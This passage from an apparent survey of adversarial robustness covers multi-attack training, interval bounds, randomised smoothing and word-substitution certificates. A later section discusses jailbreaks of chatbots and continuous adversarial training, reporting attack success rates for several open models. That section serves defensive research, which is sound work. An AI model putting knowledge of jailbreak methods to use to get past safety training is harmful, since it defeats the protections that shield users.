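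Running every attack on every image also multiplies the computation needed for training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that need less computation because they choose one attack at random each time. One of them, E-AT, is more likely to choose the attacks the network is currently weakest against.

### Attacks that training didn't include

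Robustness to one perturbation set guarantees robustness only to its subsets, and ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls usually don't contain one another. With the CIFAR-10 radii of Maini and colleagues, changing all 3,072 values of an image by 0.03 meets the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ1 norm of 92, far above the limit of 12. Changing 12 values by their full range meets the ℓ1 limit but far exceeds the other two.

Robustness to one type of attack transfers unevenly to others. In CIFAR-10 tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks had 54.5% accuracy against recolouring but only 4.8% against spatial changes. Perceptual training narrowed this gap.

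*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that includes four new attacks and tests networks on changes they hadn't trained on. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to these attacks, and that testing only on ℓ∞ attacks gives a narrow picture of robustness. MultiRobustBench compares defences across several types of attack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains networks on ℓ∞ attacks and tests them on six datasets under 23 types of perturbation, including ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions.

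These benchmarks are only as informative as their list of attacks. Once researchers tune defences to a published list, its attacks are no longer unforeseen. An average over the list can also hide a complete failure on one type of attack, so accuracy under the worst attack for each image matters more for security.

Variation regularisation, from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), tries to improve transfer to new attacks without guessing what they will be. During adversarial training, it penalises the largest difference between the network's features at any two points in the same perturbation set. If the features change slowly inside the set, they may also change slowly just outside it. But the penalty is computed only inside the set, so it offers little assurance about a very different change, such as a rotation after training on noise.

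### How far the theory reaches neural networks

Adversarial training is much like CycleRobust, since both repeatedly attack the current classifier and update it. CycleRobust's guarantees don't apply to adversarial training, because PGD isn't a perfect oracle and gradient training isn't an online learner with a known limit on its mistakes. Montasser and colleagues note that no theorem shows that adversarial training generalises to new examples, even against the same PGD attack.

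Their result for imperfect attackers is closer to practice. The learner updates its classifier after each successful attack and stops when one classifier has survived enough attacks in a row on fresh examples. A classifier that fails on 5% of examples would survive 100 such attacks only 0.6% of the time. The guarantee covers only the attacker used in training, and only if that attacker doesn't adapt. A different attacker can succeed much more often, as AutoAttack did against the max-margin network.

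A classifier facing a live attacker can keep learning after release. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, at most L attacks succeed against the best online learner, however the attacker adapts. For the 256 thresholds, L is eight. The learner needs someone to notice each attack and supply the true label. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) studies a harder version, in which the adversary also chooses the unmodified examples.

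The bounds are also far too large for real networks. A two-class network with a million 32-bit weights can represent at most 2^32,000,000 different classifiers, so the halving argument limits L to 32 million. At that value, CycleRobust's guarantee for 10% robust error requires 320 million examples, ignoring constants. L may be much smaller in practice, but nobody has a useful estimate of it for such networks.

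As far as anyone knows, no network is perfectly robust on the usual photographs and perturbation radii. If the best classifier for a two-class task had 26% robust error, a bound of twice that error would be 52%, which is worse than guessing.

The voting methods of 2026 are easier to try because they need only several adversarially trained networks, which can be trained in parallel. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether such votes reduce robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training improves robustness on the training images but worsens it on new ones. But the number of networks could be a problem. Montasser proves that for some classes, any method that relies on these training runs needs at least d\* of them, and d\* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

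## Can robustness over per-example sets be proved?

Researchers have two main ways to prove that a network gives one answer throughout a perturbation set. Bound propagation works out the range of values that each part of the network can take over the set. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Its proof has a small, known chance of being wrong, but the method works with much larger networks.

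Both methods can also find the largest radius they can certify for each image. Unlike a radius chosen using attacks, a valid certified radius can't overestimate the model's margin. But as with the certified MNIST model, the ball may contain images that people would label differently.

### Interval bounds on a small network

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, note that finding the exact worst case over an ℓ∞ ball is NP-hard, which in practice makes it too slow for large networks. Interval bound propagation settles for a bound, at about the cost of running a somewhat larger network once. Suppose a layer computes Wu + b, and each input in u has a range with a centre in c and a half-width in r. The ranges of the outputs have

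- centre: Wc + b
- half-width: |W|r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, is applied to both ends of the range.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.60 and x₂ = 0.40, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.10. The first layer computes 2x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂ and applies a ReLU to each, giving u₁ and u₂. The score is u₁ − u₂ − 0.3, and the network predicts A when the score is positive.

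| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Range | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 | – |
| x₂ | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.50 | – |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 1.10 |
| x₁ − 2x₂ | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.50 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.10 |

The score is at least 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.10, so the network predicts A everywhere in the ball. The true minimum is 0.20, and the bound is lower because it combines the smallest u₁, which occurs only at x₂ = 0.50, with the largest u₂, which occurs only at x₂ = 0.30. For radius ε, the bound is 0.7 − 6ε, which reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.117, while the model's real margin is about 0.167.

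This looseness builds up over many layers. Nurlanov and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 91.84% clean accuracy and could prove almost nothing about its robustness using interval bounds. Certified training therefore trains the network on the bounds, using the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every wrong one.

The half-widths don't have to be equal, so the same calculation works when each pixel has its own limit. Researchers have also certified that networks are robust to word substitutions in text.

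### Training each image at its certified radius

Certified training normally uses one radius for every image. Nurlanov and colleagues propose ACERT, which recalculates each image's radius during training:

1. If the network gets the unmodified image wrong, the radius is zero.
2. If the bounds prove the image robust at a preset perceptual limit, the radius is that limit. On CIFAR-10 it is 8.8/255.
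3. Otherwise, a root-finding algorithm searches for the radius at which the bound on the score reaches zero.
4. The network trains on the interval bounds at that radius.

For the small network, the certified radius is 0.117. Changing the constant in the score from −0.30 to −0.24 raises the bound by 0.06 and the certified radius by 0.01. Nurlanov and colleagues show that, in general, a small step that improves the bound at the certified radius also enlarges the radius. Two rounds of root-finding are accurate enough. They make a training step about three times slower, but the full run, including validation, takes 7.2 hours instead of 6.1.

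To compare methods, they calculate an accuracy-robustness tradeoff score, or ART:

ART = √(clean accuracy × average certified radius)

with the average radius as a percentage of the limit. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. FastIBP is an earlier method with one shared radius, and "tuned" means that the researchers chose the weight of the ordinary loss to maximise ART.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius | ART | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
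|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastIBP | 48.94% | 41.23% | 44.91 | 34.97% |
| FastIBP, tuned | 62.84% | 40.70% | 50.49 | 23.71% |
| ACERT | 62.21% | 41.80% | 50.96 | 26.61% |
| ACERT, tuned | 64.63% | 41.20% | 51.58 | 24.41% |

Without tuning, ACERT raises clean accuracy by 13 points and lowers certified accuracy at 8/255 by 8 points. Tuning FastIBP has nearly the same effect and shrinks ACERT's advantage in ART to about one point. At almost equal clean accuracy, ACERT still certifies 2.9 points more images than tuned FastIBP. The gap is wider at higher clean accuracy. At 75%, ACERT's average certified radius is 18% of the limit and FastIBP's is 9%.

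This is better evidence for per-example radii than most attack-based comparisons, because it compares ACERT with a tuned baseline across a range of clean accuracies. But much of ACERT's gain over untuned FastIBP doesn't depend on individual radii. A simpler version, which uses the full limit for every image the network gets right and zero for the rest, has an ART of 47.92, about halfway between those of untuned FastIBP and ACERT. ACERT also needs a warm-up, as IAAT does. If the limit doesn't start small and grow, untuned ACERT's ART falls to 45.32.

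ART also fixes how much accuracy counts relative to robustness. A network with 90% clean accuracy and an average radius of 30% gets the same score as one with 60% accuracy and a 45% radius, though few users would consider them equally good.

### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing starts with an ordinary base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the top class has a probability of at least p under the noise, and p is above 1/2, the smoothed answer stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

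R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof uses the base classifier that would help an attacker most. When the noise is the same everywhere, that classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary, and the attacker moves straight towards it. After a move of length d, the top class's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, the probability is at least 91% after a move of 0.5 and at least 63% after a move of 1. It stays above 50% for any move shorter than 1.16.

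On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball of that radius contains the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 5.3/255 but not the one of radius 8/255.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a formula using the two leading classes can certify an image even when the top class has less than half the votes:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, 45% for the top class and at most 20% for any other, the radius is 0.18.

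Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower bound by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, and the accepted chance of error is 0.1%, the lower bound is about 0.9993. The certified radius therefore can't exceed about 3.2σ, however robust the network is. For σ = 0.25 this limit is 0.80, so certified accuracy is zero at any larger radius.

More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. The base classifier must also classify noisy images accurately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply if the base classifier was trained only on clean images.

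### When each image gets its own noise

The best noise level, σ, varies between images, because an image far from the model's decision boundary can tolerate noise that might change the prediction for an image close to it. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) adjusts σ for each image by gradient ascent to maximise its certified radius. This lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another.

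The standard proof fails if the noise level σ changes with the input. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* explains that the original and the altered image must have the same noise distribution. Suppose the base classifier outputs A between −1 and 1 on a line and B elsewhere. At 0 with σ = 0.4, about 98.8% of noisy copies are classified as A, and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.90. If σ = 3 at 0.5, only 26% of noisy copies are classified as A, so the smoothed output there is B. The certificate at 0 is therefore false, because 0.5 is within its radius.

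One might hope to allow σ to vary a little. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how much a proof based only on p can tolerate. If the original image has noise σ₀ and a neighbour has less noise, σ₁, the neighbour can't be certified when

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p)/N))

where N is the number of pixel values. The table gives the smallest usable ratio from a slightly tighter version of this bound.

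| Dataset | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

On CIFAR-10 with p = 0.999 and σ₀ = 0.5, no neighbour inside the certified ball may have a σ below about 0.477. This is the minimum requirement, and neighbours farther away need a σ even closer to σ₀.

The limit gets stricter as the dimension grows because the length of the noise becomes predictable. For an input with 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has an ℓ2 length within about 1 of 27.7. With σ = 0.45, the length is close to 24.9. A base classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels and return class A for one and class B for the other. Real networks are unlikely to behave this way, but the certificate has to hold for any base classifier that produces the observed votes.

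### Three repairs

Alfarra and colleagues add a memory. The system stores each image it has classified, with the answer and the certified region, and follows two rules for new images:

- If the image lies inside a stored region with a different answer, it gets the stored answer, and its own region shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
- If the image lies outside that region but their regions overlap, the new region shrinks until they don't.

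The table shows the best certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at each ℓ2 radius across several starting noise levels. In all three rows, the base classifier was trained on noisy images.

| Noise | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 79.9 | 58.3 | 40.1 | 20.2 |
| Per image, at test time | 77.2 | 64.5 | 47.8 | 27.6 |
| Per image, in training and at test time | 79.8 | 66.5 | 50.4 | 29.1 |

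These gains are large, but the guarantee is weaker than a normal certificate. The memory makes later answers agree with earlier ones, so whichever image arrives first determines the answer. In a typical attack, the system receives only the altered image, so it has no stored answer for the original. Sun and colleagues add that the memory prevents the system from processing images in parallel.

Alfarra and colleagues report finding no two conflicting regions in their experiments. This doesn't show that attacks would fail, because test photographs are far apart compared with these radii, while an attacker would choose an input close to the original.

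Súkeník and colleagues use a classifier without memory and make σ vary slowly. In their main experiments, σ depends on an image's distance from its 20 nearest training images and, on CIFAR-10, can change by at most about 1% per unit of ℓ2 distance. The certificate assumes the largest and smallest σ that this limit allows at each distance.

This repair gives a valid proof but little benefit. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy improved for base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because the sudden drop at the maximum radius became less severe, but it was generally worse at 0.50. Clean accuracy didn't change significantly. The calculation is numerically unstable for images as large as ImageNet's.

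Sun and colleagues let σ take only a few values and prove that it stays constant around the image:

1. A first network, smoothed with a fixed amount of noise, chooses σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its certificate gives a radius within which the choice can't change.
2. A second network classifies the image with the chosen σ and gets a certified radius of its own.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

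If the choice of σ is certified within a radius of 0.6 and the answer within 1.1, the final certified radius is 0.6. Every input within that radius gets the same σ, so the standard proof applies, and σ can change freely beyond it. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each can be at most 0.05% to keep the total within the permitted 0.1%.

| Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Memory | Answers depend on earlier inputs, and an altered image that arrives first has no guarantee |
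| Slowly varying σ | σ can hardly adapt, and the calculation fails on ImageNet |
| Certified choice of σ | About 60% more computation, and an uncertain choice shrinks the radius |

### Regions that are longer in some directions

Smoothing can also certify a region that isn't a ball. *ANCER* (2021) gives each pixel value its own noise level θᵢ, which turns the ℓ2 ball into an ellipsoid with half-axes rθᵢ. Here r is the radius that the votes would give if the noise had standard deviation 1. For each image, an optimiser looks for the noise levels that maximise

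r · (θ₁θ₂…θₙ)^(1/n)

while keeping every half-axis at least as long as the best radius found with equal noise. With two pixels and a ball of radius 0.5, for example, an ellipse with half-axes of 0.5 and 2 would contain the whole ball and have four times its area.

The standard certificate fails again because the noise levels depend on the input. Súkeník and colleagues therefore call the method's results untrustworthy, as well as those in an early version of the work by Alfarra and colleagues. A memory could make the regions consistent, but with the drawbacks already described.

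The objective also rewards extra volume wherever the base classifier allows it. Extending the region along background pixels may be useful, but extending it towards an image of another class would certify a wrong answer. Projected displacement is designed to limit extension towards other classes.

### Certificates over learned sets

Wong and Kolter apply smoothing to their learned perturbation sets by adding noise to the generator's latent code instead of the pixels. The certified radius is then a distance in latent space. With the original photograph held fixed, the smoothed classifier's answer is guaranteed to stay the same for every code in the ball of that radius.

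The proof therefore covers only the generator's outputs, not real fog or lighting. If the generator can't reproduce a particular fog, the certificate doesn't apply to it. The certificate is also hard to use in practice, because the smoothed classifier needs the original photograph and a code, but a camera provides only the foggy photograph. Adding random codes to the foggy photograph isn't the same calculation.

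For CIFAR-10 corruptions, they set three noise levels so that the largest certifiable radius would be 2.7, 3.9 or 10.2. A quarter, half and three quarters of the recorded corruptions fall within those radii, respectively. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Latent noise σ | Clean | The 12 corruptions | New corruptions | Certified, 2.7 | Certified, 3.9 | Certified, 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
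| 0.84 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 34.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0.0 |

The 86.7% certified at radius 2.7 may be a misprint. It equals the clean accuracy in the same row, which would mean every correctly classified image was certified at that radius, yet fewer than half were certified at 3.9.

The result at radius 3.9 is more believable. At that radius, 39.4% of images have a guarantee that covers generated versions of mild corruptions such as defocus blur and JPEG compression. No images could be certified at radius 10.2. Wong and Kolter suggest this is because the noise needed at that radius produces codes with a length of about 23, near the edge of the set.

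Smoothing with the two lower noise levels also does about two points better on the 12 real corruptions than adversarial training on the learned set, but it does worse on the new corruptions.

Under recorded changes in indoor lighting, the smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly. Its certified accuracy was 12.4% at a latent radius of 7.35, which contains half of those changes. The adversarially trained network was 11 percentage points more accurate than the smoothed network on the same changes, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

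### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Sun and colleagues measured how much robustness current smoothing methods can prove. Their base classifiers remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying the image. Multiscale is an earlier adaptive method, and dual smoothing is their own. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with certified accuracy at four ℓ2 radii.

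| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0.00 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 4.89 |
| Multiscale | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 5.31 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 6.65 |

On ImageNet, the results were:

| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
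|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at most certified radii, but it rarely beats a well-chosen fixed σ. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 does better in every column except the last. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 is better up to a radius of 1.5, and σ = 1.0 is better at 2.0. The researchers had also fine-tuned dual smoothing's classifier, but they used the fixed-noise models without further tuning. Dual smoothing's advantage is that one system gives some certified accuracy over the whole range of radii.

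These certificates are slow to compute. With 10,000 noisy copies, certifying one CIFAR-10 image on a high-end graphics card took about 14 seconds with fixed noise and 23 seconds with dual smoothing. At 14 seconds per image, certifying all 10,000 test images would take about 39 hours.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based ones. On CIFAR-10, it reports higher clean and certified accuracy than the methods in a 2023 benchmark, at ℓ2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, the method outperforms all of them except some that use diffusion models.

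Researchers still mostly certify small networks against ℓ∞ changes. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer network and the usual radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change, as the clear leaders at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

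Certified networks are still far less accurate than the best networks tested only with attacks. At 8/255, untuned FastIBP's certified accuracy is less than half the accuracy of RobustBench's top network under attack, and its clean accuracy is just over half that network's. Part of this gap exists because the RobustBench network is larger and was trained on extra data.

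## How are the sets defined for text and tabular data?

A pixel value can rise by 1/255, but the word "film" can't move slightly towards "movie". For text, researchers therefore usually list the words that may replace each word. If S(x, i) is the list for the word in position i, including the word itself, the perturbation set contains every combination:

S(x) = S(x, 1) × S(x, 2) × … × S(x, L)

where L is the number of words. These sets differ from one example to the next without anyone choosing a radius. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether these film reviews are positive or negative:

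| Review | Options for each word | Texts in the set |
|---|---|---|
| A truly great film | a; truly, really, genuinely; great, superb, wonderful, terrific; film, movie | 1 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 |
| It has no plot | it; has; no; plot, storyline | 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |

The sets for real reviews are much larger. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), IMDB film reviews had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A review reaches the median if 33 of its words have nine options each.

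### Building the lists and certifying over them

Jia and colleagues adapted their lists of replacement words from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). A word's candidates are its eight nearest neighbours, within a distance limit, in a space of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) that keeps antonyms far apart. At test time, a language model removes any candidate that makes the surrounding text much less likely, so the same word can have different options in different sentences.

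The 2018 attack changed one word at a time and drew up new lists after each change, so a word could drift far from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues base every list on the original text instead. They also calculated that grouping all words connected by a chain of neighbours would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

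One way to certify a network is to draw the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the words on a list, and then apply interval bounds. If a list has two words with vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6), the box also contains (0.8, 0.6), which may not correspond to any word. Such points make the proof harder but not invalid. Training helps by adjusting the word vectors so that the boxes fit the lists more tightly.

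The table gives accuracy in per cent. SNLI is a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task and training | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 89 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| IMDB, with random substitutions | – | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| IMDB, on the bounds | 81 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI, ordinary | 83 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| SNLI, with random substitutions | – | 68.5 | 7.7 |
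| SNLI, on the bounds | 79 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

For the IMDB network trained on the bounds, robust accuracy on the 1,000 test reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%. Certifying the reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

A network can also gain certified accuracy by relying on words that have no permitted substitutes. Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside their vocabulary to prevent this, but 24,389 of the words they kept have no permitted substitutes either. Some of the certified accuracy may therefore come from ignoring the words an attacker can change.

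*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies robustness to word substitutions with a form of randomised smoothing that takes a vote among the network's predictions on copies of the text with randomly substituted words. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on BERT, a large pretrained language model.

### Whether the substitutions keep the label

These certificates assume that every combination of substitutes keeps the original label. Some substitutions in Jia and colleagues' examples, such as "toughest" for "worst" and "desperately written" for "badly written", make that doubtful.

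In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether such changes preserved a text's meaning. The 2018 attack averaged 2.70, and TextFooler, another synonym attack, averaged 3.28. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4, which meant people agreed that the text's meaning was preserved.

They then made TextFooler stricter by requiring swapped words and whole sentences to be closer in similarity, and by adding a grammar checker. On three review datasets, average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are fairly robust to synonym changes that preserve meaning and grammar. But attacks succeed less often with any smaller set, even one that leaves out valid changes.

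Adding attacked texts to BERT's training data did not significantly improve its robustness, whether the texts came from the original attack (7,382 texts) or the stricter one (825). The original attack's texts also slightly lowered clean accuracy. The researchers generated the texts only once, so the method was weaker than full adversarial training.

In the largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short reviews that nine attacks had altered to fool a classifier. People gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of unaltered ones. They therefore labelled about 28% of the altered reviews differently, and the changes account for roughly 17 of those 28 percentage points.

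Whether people still give a text its original label depends heavily on how the attack picks substitute words. For the two worst attacks, people gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both attacks use a language model to find words that fit the context. Words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often fit the same context, which probably explains much of the problem.

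For an attack based on the lists of Jia and colleagues, the figure was 84.2%, not significantly different from the figure for unaltered text. This supports their lists, but the attack changed at most 20% of the words, while the certificate covers changes to every listed word at once.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and how often people still gave the text its original label, so limiting the number of changes is a poor substitute for carefully chosen lists. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most attacks produced unnatural language and often failed to preserve the label.

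### Balls around tokens

Adversarial training can also protect chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model give a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give. Ideally, the perturbation set of a harmful request would contain every prompt expressing the same request, and the label would be the safe answer. But searching through possible wordings during training is slow.

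Continuous adversarial training avoids that search. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each one into a vector. The method changes the vectors directly. If eᵢ is the vector of token i, the set is

S(x) = { (e₁ + δ₁, …, e_L + δ_L) : ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i }

PGD finds changes that make a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to prefer a safe answer despite those changes. The model also trains on ordinary requests so that it stays useful.

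Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tested this on six open models with two to eight billion parameters. They used a radius of 0.05 for every token, and training took less than 17 minutes per model. The table gives percentages before and after training. One attack adds text to the end of a prompt, and the other rewrites the prompt. Usefulness is how often a judging model chose the model's answers over those of an older reference model, adjusted for answer length.

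| Model | Added text succeeds | Rewriting succeeds | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

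The attacks succeed much less often after training, but every model becomes less useful, with drops ranging from 14 points for Qwen2.5 to 75 for Mistral. These models are small and a few years old, so the results may differ for newer ones.

Fu and Wang propose a penalty that evens out how strongly the model's table of token vectors stretches different directions. With it, Vicuna's usefulness after training was 65.1% instead of 36.7%, but attacks that added text succeeded 16.4% of the time instead of 12.6%. On Llama-3.1, usefulness was lower with the penalty, at 29.7%, and robustness was about the same. They also weighted the safety part of the objective at 0.1 in the new method and 0.5 in the old one, so the penalty may not be what preserved Vicuna's usefulness.

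### Vectors that match no text

Almost every point in these balls lies between tokens and corresponds to no text. People can't read such a point, so it has no true label in the usual sense, and the correctness definition doesn't apply. Users can't type it either, although an attacker running an open model could feed the vectors in directly.

If the ball around each token contains no other token, the original prompt is the only real text in the set, so robustness over the set guarantees nothing about any other prompt. The set also fixes the number of tokens, so it excludes a prompt with text added to the end, however large the radius is. The boxes that Jia and colleagues use also contain points that match no text, but they include every listed substitute.

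Embedding balls are therefore useful only if the robustness they produce transfers to real prompts. The results against rewritten prompts show that much of it does, at least for the attacks tested.

Fu and Wang try to explain this transfer with a simplified model, a linear transformer that solves regression problems. They prove an upper bound on its error under attack, which includes a term proportional to

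(σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σ values measure how strongly the embedding stretches its input in d different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If these values stay fixed, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound, but training can change them. When ε is 0.05, ε⁴ is only about 0.000006, so the radius hardly affects the bound unless σ_min is also very small. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't explain how robustness extends to discrete text.

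Researchers can also combine embedding attacks with some attacks on actual tokens. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that does this and takes about as long to run as embedding attacks alone.

### Different limits for different features

A table's columns have different units, so one limit rarely suits them all. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, therefore replace the usual limit with

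‖Ωδ‖p ≤ ε

where the matrix Ω determines how much each change counts. If Ω is diagonal, it gives each feature its own weight. It can also take correlations into account by measuring the change as √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data.

In a German dataset of loan applications, loan size and repayment period have a correlation of 0.62. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is 1 under an ℓ2 norm. The weighted measure in the table counts changes to the repayment period double, so that feature alone can change by at most 0.5.

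| Change in loan size and period | Ordinary length | Weighted | With correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.07 |

The ordinary ball allows all three changes. The weighted set allows only the last, and the correlation-based set allows only the first, in which both features rise together, as they usually do in the data.

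Erdemir and colleagues also set weights by importance, allowing larger changes to features more closely related to the label. This covers the changes an attacker would probably find most useful, but they may also alter the true label. For example, a loan may be safer if the applicant really has more savings.

Ω is the same for every example, but training perturbs only malware, bad credit risks and spammers. The perturbation set of a harmless file contains only the file itself, since nobody gains by making it look malicious.

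The next table compares ordinary training, adversarial training with a uniform ball, and adversarial training with correlations taken from the harmless class. It gives clean accuracy, then the percentage of attacked examples the network still caught. Both adversarial methods used changes of about the same average Euclidean length.

| Task | Ordinary | Uniform ball | With correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
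| Windows malware | 96.6 / 73 | 95.8 / 86.3 | 95.8 / 89.0 |
| PDF malware | 99.5 / 11.1 | 97.6 / 87.4 | 97.8 / 92.9 |
| Credit risk | 69.7 / 60 | 66.2 / 68.0 | 66.0 / 69.8 |
| Twitter spam, C&W attack | – | 86.5 / 52.8 | 87.6 / 61.9 |

The malware results are the most convincing because the attacks altered real files and kept them working. For Windows malware, allowing changes only in the three feature groups that those attacks affect raised the figure further, to 92.0%, but this requires knowing the attack in advance.

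The credit result is much weaker. Only 155 applications were attacked, so the gain of 1.8 points amounts to fewer than three applications. About 70% of the applicants in the dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would give roughly the same clean accuracy as ordinary training.

Erdemir and colleagues also certified the spam network trained with the uniform ball. Changing the certified set from a uniform ball to a correlation-based one raised the share of spammers certified from 34.7% to 80.2%. The network hadn't changed, so the increase doesn't show that it became more robust. It detected only 54.9% of attacked spammers, which suggests many of the attack's changes were outside the correlation-based set.

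### Costs and rules

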